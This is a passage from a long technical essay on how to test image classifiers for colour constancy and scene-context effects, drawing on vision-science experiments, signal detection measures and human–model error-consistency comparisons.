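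People couldn't be expected to solve that last version either, because nothing in the picture shows the real light on the object. The networks' failure is therefore evidence that they used the surroundings to judge the light. It also suggests a complication for context tests that paste objects into new scenes. If a test pastes a mug photographed under a warm bulb into a picture taken in neutral light, a network with good color constancy may misjudge the mug's color because it takes the new surroundings into account.

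The ten copies of DeepCC differed more than their shared design would suggest. Removing the patches reduced accuracy by about 20 percent in one copy and 60 percent in another. Covering only the red patch reduced it by 22 percent in one copy and 2.3 percent in another. A tester who examines only one trained copy may therefore attribute that copy's quirks to the design.

### Why daylight colors may be easier

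DeepCC's average index was highest under the yellowish light, at 0.86, and lowest under the reddish one, at 0.64. Its training lights were natural, so they varied mostly along the daylight range from yellowish to bluish. The reddish test light was the farthest from any training light. Similarity to the training lights is therefore a likely explanation for the difference.

People are less likely to notice a change of light along the blue-yellow direction than along the green-red one, which some researchers take as a sign that vision compensates better for daylight changes. This evidence is indirect, because someone can miss a change of light and still misjudge a surface's color. Gegenfurtner and colleagues' office experiment measured color choices directly, and participants' choices agreed better between two lights that differed along the direction in which daylight varies than between two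 that differed at right angles to that direction.

Flachot and colleagues suggest that experience with natural light may also explain the human bias. This is plausible because their network acquired the same bias with no built-in preference for daylight. A stronger test would train a copy of the network on lights that vary mainly between green and red. If the copy then showed its advantage under those lights instead, that would confirm the role of experience in the network, though people could still have the bias for another reason.

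A network can have good color constancy without organizing colors as people do. In one of DeepCC's later layers, the distances between colors closely matched the Munsell arrangement, which is based on human judgments. The match was much poorer in ResNet-50 and the other larger networks, although they identified the surface colors more accurately.

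## How vision science measures the effect of a scene

A kitchen scene may help a person make out a blurry mug, or it may only make "mug" a better guess. Vision scientists have argued about this difference for about fifty years, and their experiments include controls that many context tests for classifiers lack.

### A scene shown before the object

In 1975, Palmer asked people to name drawings of single objects, each shown very briefly. Before each drawing, they saw a scene that suited the object, a scene that didn't, or no scene. People were right most often after a suitable scene and least often after an unsuitable one. The scene also affected how often they mistook the object for one that looked similar.

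The answers fitted a model from research on word recognition. In that model, each possible answer has a strength, which is the support it gets from the drawing multiplied by the support it gets from the scene:

share of "mug" answers = strength of "mug" / sum of the strengths of all answers

Suppose a drawing supports "mug" and "flowerpot" equally and nothing else. Without a scene, people answer "mug" half the time. If a kitchen quadruples the support for "mug", that share rises to 80 percent, and if a garden does the same for "flowerpot", it falls to 20 percent. Since the drawing itself contributes the same support each time, the scene can change people's answers a lot even if they see the object no better.

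### Breaking the rules of a scene

In *Scene Perception* (1982), Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz tested whether an object's surroundings affect perception itself. They thought Palmer's experiment had not tested this directly. They drew 42 objects on clear sheets and laid them over 17 background drawings, such as a kitchen and a street. Each of 96 students first read an object's name, such as "fire hydrant". A scene then appeared for 150 milliseconds, too short for a second look. A mask of random lines followed, with a dot where one of the objects had been, and the student said whether that was the named object.

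The object at the dot either looked normal or broke one or more of five rules. The table gives the results for single violations and for the one triple violation. d′ is sensitivity, as in the lighting experiments, and a false alarm is a "yes" when the object at the dot was not the one named. The researchers adjusted the figures for each object's size, camouflage and distance from the center of gaze, and for how easily people detected it in a normal scene.

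| What is wrong with the object | Example | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A hydrant on the sidewalk | 16% | 1.70 |
| The background shows through it | A building's outline crosses the hydrant | 13% | 1.77 |
| It is unlikely in the scene | A hydrant in a kitchen | 15% | 1.42 |
| It has no support | A floating hydrant | 16% | 1.24 |
| It is in the wrong place | A hydrant on top of a mailbox | 17% | 1.05 |
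| It is the wrong size | A hydrant larger than a building | 27% | 0.61 |
| It is unlikely, unsupported and the wrong size | A giant sofa floating over a street | 21% | 0.76 |

Sensitivity generally fell as the number of violations rose. Before the adjustments, d′ was 1.62 for normal objects and 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54 for objects with one, two and three violations. The ranking of individual violations is less certain, because each condition had only 14 to 27 drawings. Objects that were both the wrong size and unlikely had a d′ of 1.11, compared with 0.61 for objects that were only the wrong size. A second violation is unlikely to make an object easier to detect, so the particular drawings probably caused some of these differences.

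In a second experiment, 48 people knew which object to look at and where, and judged whether anything was wrong with it. They caught 88 percent of the violations, with about 10 percent false alarms, but often missed a background showing through an object. That may be why this violation did not hurt performance in the first experiment. A context test for classifiers also needs to check how often people notice each violation, because a classifier's resistance to a violation means little if people hardly notice it.

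The researchers also asked about normal objects that shared a scene with an odd one, which they called innocent bystanders. A sofa floating over the street was harder to detect, but the hydrant on the sidewalk was not. The odd object therefore hadn't stopped people from making sense of the scene as a whole.

### Seeing better or guessing better

Hollingworth and Henderson objected in 1998 that such results might come from guessing. A person who has read "fire hydrant" and then glimpses a street may answer "yes" without having seen a hydrant, while a person who glimpses a kitchen will tend to answer "no". Signal detection theory, from which d′ comes, can separate a willingness to say "yes" from an ability to detect the object. The willingness is the criterion, usually written c:

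c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

A negative c means that the person leans toward "yes", and a positive c means that the person leans toward "no". Suppose people look for mugs in kitchens and on lawns:

| Scene | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Lawn | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | +0.29 |

People correctly report a mug 20 percentage points more often in kitchens, but they also report a mug that isn't there 20 points more often. They are equally good at telling mugs from other objects in both places.

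The calculation goes wrong if the experimenter combines the false alarms from both scenes. The combined rate is 30 percent, which gives a d′ of 1.37 for kitchens and 0.78 for lawns, a difference in sensitivity that doesn't exist. According to *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects*, Hollingworth and Henderson criticized the 1982 experiment for this error. When an unlikely object was at the dot, its name was always unlikely for the scene, but only 30 percent of the names were unlikely on trials where the right answer was "no". Unlikely names drew fewer false alarms, so the combined false-alarm rate was too high to match the hits for unlikely objects.

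Biederman and colleagues had anticipated a different version of the objection, that people answered "no" whenever something looked wrong at the dot. If so, violations should have reduced false alarms as well as hits, but false alarms rose by 2.7 points. This is a good reply for objects of the wrong size, because a hydrant is likely in a street whatever its size, and false alarms rose from 16 to 27 percent while detection got worse. The reply is weaker for unlikely objects, where the name itself could prompt a guess, and most image-classifier tests vary likelihood.

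Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment, measuring false-alarm rates separately for fitting and unfitting objects. In another version, people saw a scene and then chose which of two objects it had contained. If both objects suit the scene equally well, knowing the scene doesn't help people choose. With these controls, the advantage for fitting objects did not reappear. They concluded that people recognize objects and scenes separately and combine the two only when deciding on an answer.

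A tester can apply the same calculation to a classifier. In the Waterbirds test, CLIP's hit rate for waterbirds was 88.3 percent on water and 70.1 percent on land. Its false-alarm rate (landbirds called "waterbird") was 9.5 percent on water and 0.9 percent on land. These rates give a d′ of 2.50 on water and 2.89 on land, while c rises from 0.06 to 0.92. CLIP separated the two kinds of bird at least as well on land, but its criterion for answering "waterbird" was much stricter there. The d′ on land is imprecise because it depends on a very small false-alarm rate. If that rate were 2 percent, d′ would be 2.58. In either case, the 18-point drop in recognized waterbirds looks like a change in criterion, so a separate cutoff for each background could undo much of it, whereas changing the cutoff could not restore lost sensitivity.

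### Naming objects after a brief view

After this criticism, researchers turned to naming tasks, according to *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*. Participants briefly see an object in a natural scene and type its name, so they have no suggested name to agree with. In a well-known example from 2004, Davenport and Potter showed color pictures for 80 milliseconds, followed by a mask. *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* lists this experiment among several in which people recognized objects faster and more accurately in a fitting scene.

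Asking people to name the object removes the bias toward answering "yes", but they can still guess from the scene. Someone who glimpses a pale cylinder in a kitchen may type "mug" even if it is something else. To measure this, an experimenter can put a different pale cylinder, such as a candle, in the same kitchen and count how often people type "mug".

*The roles of scene priming and location priming in object-scene consistency effects* argues against another possibility, that a fitting scene only helps people find the object. People in that experiment recognized objects better when the objects fit the scene, and practice with the objects' locations did not significantly affect this advantage. The paper also points out that Davenport and Potter's participants were looking straight at the objects and did not need to search.

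*The influence of scene context on object recognition* cites studies that found scenes also affect eye movements and the brain's electrical activity. These measures don't depend on the answer a person chooses to give, but they can be interpreted in other ways. Biederman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people's first look at an unlikely object lasted 350 milliseconds longer than their first look at a likely one. They think most of the extra time reflects interest in the object rather than difficulty recognizing it, because people who know where to look can detect objects with 90 percent accuracy after seeing them for only 100 milliseconds.

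Research on fitting scenes has since moved beyond how people name objects. In *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, Markov and Võ (2025) studied how a scene affects what people retain about an object's state, such as whether a box is open or closed. They also mention that researchers had difficulty replicating the early results with line drawings. It is well established that a scene influences people's answers, but it remains less clear how much of the influence comes before recognition and how much comes afterward.

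A background can also interfere with recognition without suggesting any particular object. Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli (2024), in *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition*, measured the range of detail, from coarse to fine, that people use to sort ImageNet pictures into 16 categories. Removing the background widened this range from one octave (a doubling of fineness) to about one and a half. The result comes from a conference abstract, but it suggests that removing the background removes clutter as well as clues. A classifier that does better without the background may have had difficulty separating the object from it, even if the background didn't suggest a wrong answer.

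### The same photographs for people and networks

In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) tested people and neural networks on 2,259 photographs of objects from 55 categories. Participants first saw a box marking where the object would be. They then saw the photograph, usually for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word to name the object. An answer counted as correct if it matched any name given by a separate group who had unlimited time. Each of the ten experiments had 80 participants.

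The networks chose from 55 labels. One of the networks, CATNet, was built by Zhang and colleagues and receives both an enlarged crop of the object and the whole photograph. They trained it on ordinary photographs and did not retrain it for the altered ones. A standard network that received only the whole photograph performed close to chance, partly because nothing told it which object to name. A tester should make sure that a classifier isn't marked wrong for naming the kettle when the target is the mug beside it.

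How much the scene helped depended mostly on object size. When people saw only the box around the object, they named 14 percent of the smallest objects (about 1 degree of visual angle) and 67 percent of the largest (about 8 degrees). The full photograph raised their accuracy 4.7-fold for the smallest objects but only 1.1-fold for the largest. It raised CATNet's accuracy 2.5-fold for the smallest and 1.05-fold for the largest.

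Zhang and colleagues then altered the surroundings in several ways:

- **Blur.** On photographs 1,280 pixels wide, people lost nothing when the surroundings had a blur of up to 8 pixels. At 32 pixels, the scene no longer helped.
- **Scrambling.** Cutting the photograph into four pieces and rearranging those without the object did no harm. Using 16 or 64 pieces did, although CATNet got worse only with 64.
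- **Texture.** The researchers replaced the scene with a synthetic texture that had similar fine-grained statistics but no recognizable layout. This didn't help people and even made them slightly worse than with no surroundings. It helped CATNet a little, but only with the smallest objects.

People did about equally well whether they saw the picture for 50, 100 or 200 milliseconds. A mask shown after 50 or 100 milliseconds reduced the benefit of the scene but didn't affect recognition of objects shown alone, so people seem to need some further processing after the picture disappears to use the scene. When the scene came before the object, as in Palmer's experiment, even 25 milliseconds of the scene helped. CATNet's accuracy didn't depend on time either, but this comparison is loose because the researchers simply chose to count one step of its computation as 25 milliseconds.

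Zhang and colleagues also pasted objects into other photographs, some of scenes that suited that kind of object and some of scenes that didn't. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) list human accuracy on these images beside that of four networks. CRTNet, which they designed, and CATNet both combine a crop of the object with the whole picture. They also adapted Faster R-CNN, an object detector, to the task, and their DenseNet receives only the crop. The table gives the percentage correct for the smallest and largest objects.

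| | Object size | Original photo | Pasted, fitting scene | Pasted, unfitting scene | Object alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | smallest | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| CRTNet | smallest | 50.2 | 43.9 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| CATNet | smallest | 37.5 | 29.2 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | smallest | 24.9 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| DenseNet | smallest | 13.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| People | largest | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
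| CRTNet | largest | 92.9 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
| CATNet | largest | 81.8 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 74.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | largest | 71.5 | 64.3 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| DenseNet | largest | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 74.9 |

People and every network did worse with an unfitting scene than with no scene. But, as with ImageNet-9, the fairest measure of the scene's effect is the gap between the two pasted conditions. Across the four object sizes tested, this gap was 12 to 27 points for people, 21 to 40 for CRTNet and 26 to 47 for CATNet. These two networks, which combine crop and scene, therefore depended more on a fitting scene than people did. The scene may also help a network more because it chooses from only 55 labels, while people could type any word.

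Pasting the smallest objects from their original photographs into another fitting scene lowered people's accuracy by 37 points and CRTNet's by only 6. People may have noticed that the object was the wrong size for its new surroundings, or they may have relied on details of the original photograph. If so, CRTNet was more robust only because it used less of the information in the picture.

### Floating mugs in rendered rooms

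To avoid pasting objects into images, Bomatter and colleagues rendered 36 kinds of household objects in seven virtual apartments. A mug might stand on a table, hang a quarter of a meter above it, sit somewhere unlikely, or be two to four times its normal size. Some objects were both unsupported and in an unlikely place, and others appeared against a background of plain gray or noise. The set has 15,773 images. The human experiment had 400 participants and used the same 200-millisecond view and typed answers.

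People named objects most accurately in normal surroundings, and the scene helped most with small objects. Lifting an object off its support, moving it to an unlikely place or enlarging it reduced accuracy. The drop for enlarged objects is surprising because larger objects are normally easier to recognize, but it agrees with the large effect of size in the 1982 experiment. Small objects that were both unlikely and unsupported were much harder to name than small objects with no surroundings.

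CRTNet's accuracy followed a pattern similar to people's. Normal surroundings raised it by about 4 points, and for small objects it was lower with every violation than with no scene. Across the 12 combinations of six conditions and two object sizes, CRTNet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89.

That correlation is weak evidence that CRTNet uses scenes as people do. A version that based its answer on the crop alone also reached 0.89. Both people and networks are less accurate on small objects, and half of the 12 combinations had small objects, so object size could account for much of the agreement. Human-like results on one set of images may also not carry over to another. CATNet's correlations with people were 0.87 to 0.95 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but only 0.36 in the rendered rooms.

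All these networks are several years old, and none is a vision-language model. Both sets of images are public, so a tester could show them to a current model. The rendered rooms are probably the better choice, because Zhang and colleagues took their photographs from COCO, a widely used collection that may be in the model's training data.

### Borrowing these designs for a classifier

The rules from 1982 allow a more detailed test than comparing one fitting background with one unfitting one. Bersch and colleagues' distance scale has many steps, but it grades only how unlikely an object is. A tester with a mug, a table and a printed kitchen backdrop can also raise the mug on a clear stand so that it appears to float, put it on top of the kettle, or replace it with a giant copy. Before testing the classifier, a few people should rate how odd each arrangement looks from 1 to 10. If floating mugs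 average 9 and misplaced ones 4, a larger drop in the classifier's performance on floating mugs doesn't show that support matters more than position, because the floating mugs also looked odder.

To check for guessing, the tester photographs a similar object, such as a small bowl, in every arrangement and records how strongly the classifier favors "mug" over "bowl". Within each scene, the tester calculates the share of mug–bowl pairs in which the classifier favors "mug" more strongly for the mug photograph. This share measures sensitivity without requiring a cutoff. If it is 95 percent in both the kitchen and the lawn scenes, but the classifier favors "mug" less on the lawn for both objects, the lawn has shifted the criterion. If the share falls to 70 percent on the lawn, the classifier is worse at telling mugs from bowls there. The mug and the bowl should be the same size and stand in the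 same spot, so that size and position don't affect the comparison.

A test should include at least two object sizes and score each separately. The tester should also calculate the object's size after the software shrinks the photograph. One of the smallest objects in Zhang and colleagues' pictures is about 24 pixels wide in a photograph 1,280 pixels wide. When the photograph is shrunk to 224 pixels wide, a common input size for classifiers, the object is only about 4 pixels wide. A classifier given only the shrunken photograph can do little more than guess from the scene. CATNet and CRTNet also received an enlarged crop. Running the test once with the whole photograph and once with a crop from the full-resolution file shows whether the classifier relied on the scene because the object had too few pixels.

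## What benchmarks and vision-science tests each reveal

ImageNet-C, a machine-learning benchmark, scores a classifier on millions of edited photographs. In a vision-science test, Gegenfurtner and colleagues measured people's color constancy with 17 familiar objects. The table compares these two examples.

| | ImageNet-C | Color constancy in furnished rooms |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | 15 kinds of digital damage, at five strengths | The color of the daylight |
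| What stays fixed | The photograph under the damage | The object to match, the person and the color samples |
| Number of items | 50,000 photographs in 75 versions each | 17 objects |
| Response | One of 1,000 labels | One of 1,600 color chips |
| Instructions | None, because training has fixed the task | Pick the chip that best matches the absent object |
| Time to adapt | None | At least two minutes in each light |
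| Reference points of the score | 0 for no errors, 100 for as many as AlexNet | 0 if the choice follows the light reaching the eye, 1 if it follows the surface |
| Reading the results | As an average over photographs and kinds of damage | For each object and light, then as an average |

With 50,000 photographs, the margin of error on an accuracy of 75 percent is about 0.4 points, so a benchmark of that size can distinguish models that differ by a single point. The room experiment, with seventeen objects, is too small for that, but it links each wrong choice to one object and one light, such as the red candle in reddish light. A tester could also read benchmark results photograph by photograph, but the published scores are usually averages.

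A person's eyes adapt to lighting over minutes. Most classifiers process each picture independently, so they have no exact equivalent of this adaptation. The closest is the camera's automatic white balance.

### Why a good result on one does not carry over to the other

A classifier can score high on a benchmark by using a rule the tester did not expect. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones among short distracting lines. It got 99.95 percent right on new pictures of the same kind, compared with 88 percent for people. Without retraining, it also worked on curved outlines and outlines with more sides, but its accuracy fell close to chance when the researchers changed the width or color of the lines.

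They then trained BagNet-33, a network that can use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so it can't follow a whole outline. It still reached almost 90 percent, mostly by finding loose ends on short lines. A network could therefore do well without tracing the outline, which the test had seemed to require. Similarly, a classifier can name mugs correctly under every lamp by their handles, without separating the light from the surface. An average score can also hide a complete lack of constancy, as it did for the color-sorting program that worked mostly in neutral light.

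A high constancy index doesn't make a classifier safe to use. The index is measured on a few surfaces under a few lights, usually in a tidy scene. DeepCC had a median index of 1.0 in the simulated room it was trained on, but that doesn't show how it would handle clutter, motion blur or a dirty lens. The index also doesn't depend on how close the classes are. Suppose a machine sorts two shades of paint that are 3 color units apart, and a lamp shifts colors by 20 units toward the other shade. An index of 0.9 leaves an error of 2 units, which is enough to put the paint nearer to the wrong shade.

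### A classifier score with constancy's two reference points

Flachot and colleagues could compute an ordinary constancy index for DeepCC because its outputs were colors, and the distance between two colors can be measured. Labels such as "steel" and "brass" have no such distance, but a tester can keep the two reference points by using trials in which the light makes one surface look like another and counting how often the classifier assigns each surface's label.

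The following numbers are an illustration. In 200 such trials, 150 answers name the true surface, 30 name the surface that the raw pixels suggest, and 20 name something else. Accuracy is 75 percent. Leaving out the 20 other answers gives

surface score = surface answers / (surface answers + pixel answers) = 150 / 180 = 83 percent

The score is 0 if the classifier always follows the light reaching the camera and 100 percent if it always follows the surface. The 20 other answers are a different kind of error. If a gray mug under a warm bulb has the same pixel values as an orange one, the answer "orange" suggests that the classifier failed to allow for the bulb, but "green" doesn't. Someone who counted every error as a failure of constancy would report 50 failures instead of 30.

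In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) describe shape bias, a common score for classifiers. The test has 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The tester discards every answer that matches neither object and calculates the share of the remaining answers that match the shape. People score 96 percent. Wolff, Klein and colleagues point out that a model can also score high by following the shape in a few pictures and giving answers that match neither object for the others.

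The surface score has this weakness too. With 15 surface answers, 3 pixel answers and 182 others, the score would still be 83 percent, although accuracy would be 7.5 percent. The tester should therefore report accuracy alongside the score, as *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) does for the shape bias of vision-language models. One version of InstructBLIP had a shape bias of 68 percent and an accuracy of 80 percent.

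The trials also need to include orange mugs under a bluish light. If all the mugs were gray and lit by a warm bulb, a classifier that always answers "gray" would get a perfect surface score. With the orange reflectance used earlier, (0.5, 0.4, 0.25), a light of (0.5, 0.625, 1.0) gives pixel values of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which look gray. The same classifier now scores 100 percent on the gray mugs and 0 on the orange ones. The tester should report the two scores separately, because their average of 50 percent could be mistaken for partial constancy.

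Two more checks make the score easier to interpret. First, the classifier should name both surfaces correctly under neutral light. If it doesn't, it may be unable to name the colors at all. Second, the surface score should fall sharply if the tester masks everything except a matte mug, because the mug's pixels alone aren't enough to determine the light. If the score stays high, the file probably contains some other clue to the answer.

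### Comparing people and models fairly

To show that a classifier is better or worse than people, a test must be fair to both. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system does in a particular test from what it can do. A person who can't name a breed of dog may still see the dog clearly, and a network that fails on a tiny picture might succeed on a larger one.

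Funke and colleagues show how much the test procedure can affect the result. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped and shrank photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, recognition dropped by 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision programs, so the researchers concluded that people used features that the programs lacked. But they had used people's answers to choose the crops. When Funke and colleagues instead used BagNet-33's outputs to find the smallest crops it could recognize, its recognition dropped by 0.99.

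This removes the evidence that only people show a sudden drop, but it doesn't show that the two drops are equally steep. The human score is the share of people who named the object, and people fail at slightly different sizes, which makes the average drop more gradual. The score for BagNet-33 is one network's confidence in the correct label, which can drop suddenly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 if the network is overconfident.

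A fair comparison gives people and networks the same images and answer options, and limits how long people look. With unlimited time, people can move their eyes around the picture and reason about it, which a network that processes the picture once can't do. A limit of 200 milliseconds makes the comparison with such a network closer, but there is no obvious equivalent limit for a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

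Previous experience is the hardest thing to match between people and networks. An adult has seen mugs in many kitchens and at all times of day. A network may have seen only its training photographs, though these may include the test pictures if those are public. The tester can at least give both the same practice. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), each of 19 models first saw the same four labeled examples. The examples made the models' answers unstable, so such a test is worth repeating with several sets of examples.

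It is also unfair to assume that people would get everything right. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Researchers can avoid this bias by testing people on the same pictures.

### Do people and models fail on the same pictures?

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. The people completed 85,120 trials in total. In each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the person chose one of 16 categories, such as "chair" or "dog". Most of the models had 1,000 labels, including many breeds of dog, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of all the labels in each category.

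Only four to ten people saw each image set, but each completed between 160 and 1,280 trials. The researchers preferred this to recruiting many people online because they could control the viewing distance, calibrate the screen and check everyone's eyesight. The sets included sketches, silhouettes, blur, noise, low contrast and false colors. None of the sets changed the light source or swapped the background, so the results are only indirect evidence about lighting and context.

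The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, averaged 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 72 percent for people. The size of the training set affected accuracy more than the network's design did.

Two observers with the same accuracy can still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures this difference. It is the same κ as in the test with two lights, here calculated between a person and a model.

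Suppose two observers each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68 pictures. If 12 of each observer's 20 errors fall on the same pictures, they agree on 84, and error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Two observers who are each 95 percent accurate agree on at least 90 percent of the pictures, even if they never get the same picture wrong.

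Noisy Student was far more accurate than ResNet-50, but its error consistency with people was lower, at 0.17 compared with 0.21. CLIP had the highest value, 0.28. More accurate models made more human-like errors on only five of the 17 image sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

The models' errors were more like one another's than like people's, especially if the models had learned from the same images. On sketches, error consistency was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were both trained on ImageNet, and 0.44 between two copies of ResNet-50 trained on different images. A company that adds a second classifier as a safeguard should therefore choose one with different training data, or both may fail on the same photographs.

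### What newer models score

Wolff and colleagues report newer results on the same benchmark. ViT-22B is a very large vision transformer, and Imagen is an image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures.

| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.43 |
| ViT-22B | 80% | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 78% | 0.28 |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred pictures | 72% | 0.37 |

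Other researchers had suggested that Imagen made more human-like errors because it had learned to generate images. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They blurred the pictures for an ordinary OpenCLIP model without retraining it, and its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.37, well above Imagen's.

People also lose fine detail when they see a picture for only 200 milliseconds, so the unblurred pictures contained information that people couldn't use. The researchers chose the blur strength using the benchmark itself, which would tend to make the result look better. But a filter based on separate measurements of human vision did almost as well, at 0.365. Part of the earlier gap between people and models therefore came from giving them unequal input.

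Accuracy also limits how high error consistency can go. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible value on this benchmark is 0.674, for a model that is right 67 percent of the time, and that the limit falls toward zero as accuracy approaches 100 percent. If neither observer makes any errors, the formula divides zero by zero. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of harder distortions in *LAION-C* and found that the best models now match or outperform people. They regard further gains as a sign of less human-like vision. Error consistency is useful for studying how a model works, but it is a poor target for a product such as a warehouse camera, which shouldn't repeat the packers' mistakes.

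Some recent commercial models fail on nearly the same pictures as people, at least in one small test. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models 80 of the silhouettes from the 2021 benchmark. People were right 71.9 percent of the time, and their average error consistency with one another was 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of these reached that consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.589, followed by GPT-5.4 at 0.536, GPT-5.5 at 0.510 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 0.493.

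Newer versions were not always more human-like. Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6 (78.7 percent against 77.5), but its error consistency was only 0.389. With 80 pictures, some of these differences could be due to chance. Even among the ten people, consistency between pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The silhouettes and people's answers have also been public for years, so they may be in the models' training data. Silhouettes contain no shading or background, so these results don't show whether the models share people's errors when the light or the scene changes.

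### Prediction or controlled experiment

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object to using such scores to decide whether networks see as people do, because good prediction doesn't require a shared mechanism. A digital clock can predict the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, though the two work in entirely different ways. Bowers and colleagues are responding to the many researchers who call deep networks the best available models of human vision, largely because networks predict people's errors and the activity of brain cells better than other models do.

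They also object to averaging over changes that should be kept separate. Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks by their similarity to the primate visual system, includes recordings from monkeys that viewed objects on unrelated backgrounds. The objects varied in size, position and angle, but each network gets a single score for all the pictures. That score can't show whether a network handles changes in size as a monkey does but changes in position differently. Brain-Score also uses the 2021 data from Geirhos and colleagues and averages over all 17 sets, which hides the effect of any one manipulation.

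Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one property of a picture at a time and check whether the network shows the same effect as people. They argue that, by this standard, networks explain almost none of the findings of vision science. They also recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a model is very likely to fail if it is wrong in the relevant way.

The work on Imagen supports their case. A benchmark had shown that Imagen's errors were unusually human-like, but Imagen differed from the other models in many ways, and researchers suggested the wrong cause. Changing only the sharpness of the pictures led to a better explanation.

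Controlled experiments can also mislead researchers who generalize too far from the networks they tested. In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre found that small networks struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same, while a version with an attention mechanism did not. They concluded that feedback, which the human visual system has, was probably important for such tasks. Funke and colleagues then trained a standard ResNet-50, which has no feedback, on 23 visual puzzles, including some of this kind. It reached high accuracy on all of them with 28,000 training pictures, while the earlier study had used a million.

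A 2023 reply to Bowers and colleagues, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms*, proposes the remedy in its title. DeepCC, which acquired color constancy from varied training light, is an example of what better data can do. But the remedy doesn't settle how to test the improved networks. Flachot and colleagues could identify the cause of DeepCC's color constancy only because their control network differed in nothing but the training light. Bowers and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment.

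A tester who only wants a reliable camera doesn't need to settle the question of human vision. The practical lesson of the dispute is that a classifier's average score over many pictures is good for estimating how often it will fail but poor for finding out why.

### A combined test plan

The controlled test should come first because it is small and a failure helps the tester identify something to fix. A tester who starts with a large collection of photographs may blame the wrong cause. In the experiments with photographed screens, for example, automatic exposure lowered accuracy far more than switching off the lamps did. The one exception is when a tester has dozens of candidate models and can use published benchmark scores to discard the weakest before testing the rest.

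1. **Controlled pairs.** Photograph about 50 objects, changing the lamp alone, the backdrop alone and then both. Record the accuracy drop and the flip rate for each change. If dim light costs 20 points, fix that before collecting anything else.

2. **Conflict trials.** If the labels depend on color or material, add trials in which the light makes one surface look like another. Report the surface score for each direction, with accuracy and the share of other answers.

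3. **A sample from the place of use.** Collect a few thousand photographs there, with each kind of light and background as common as it is in normal work. This gives the best estimate of how often the classifier will be wrong. A public benchmark is a weak substitute, because its mix of conditions is different.

4. **A check of the two results against each other.** Suppose the controlled test gave 90 percent accuracy in bright light and 80 percent in dim light, and 30 percent of the work takes place in dim light. The expected accuracy is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 percent. If the sample gives 78 percent, something that the controlled test didn't vary may be causing the other 9 points. Sort the errors into groups, turn the largest group into new controlled pairs, and test again.

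5. **People.** Test people on the same pictures if the labels are in doubt or if anyone plans to claim that the classifier matches human performance. Otherwise, spend the money on more photographs for the sample.

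## When a change in the answer is a fault and when it is useful

People's color constancy is rarely perfect, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether every departure from it is a failure of the visual system or whether some are reasonable responses. Someone testing a classifier faces the same question. If the classifier recognizes a blurry mug in a kitchen but labels it a "flowerpot" on a lawn, the flip rate counts the change, but the tester still has to decide whether to train it away. Doing so can do harm, because a classifier that ignores the scene can't use it to help identify objects.

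### Counting every change as an error

On the strictest view, the label describes the object, changing the lighting or background does not change the object, and an answer is right only if it matches the object. A classifier that gives two different labels to a controlled pair must therefore be wrong at least once.

That conclusion is hard to dispute for a label such as "mug". But it concerns single answers, and a wrong answer doesn't always mean a bad classifier. A forecaster who predicts rain whenever rain is 90 percent likely will be wrong one time in ten, and nobody with the same information could do better. A changed answer can also be a correction, from wrong to right. And a classifier that never changes its answer may be ignoring evidence, as the research on excessive invariance showed.

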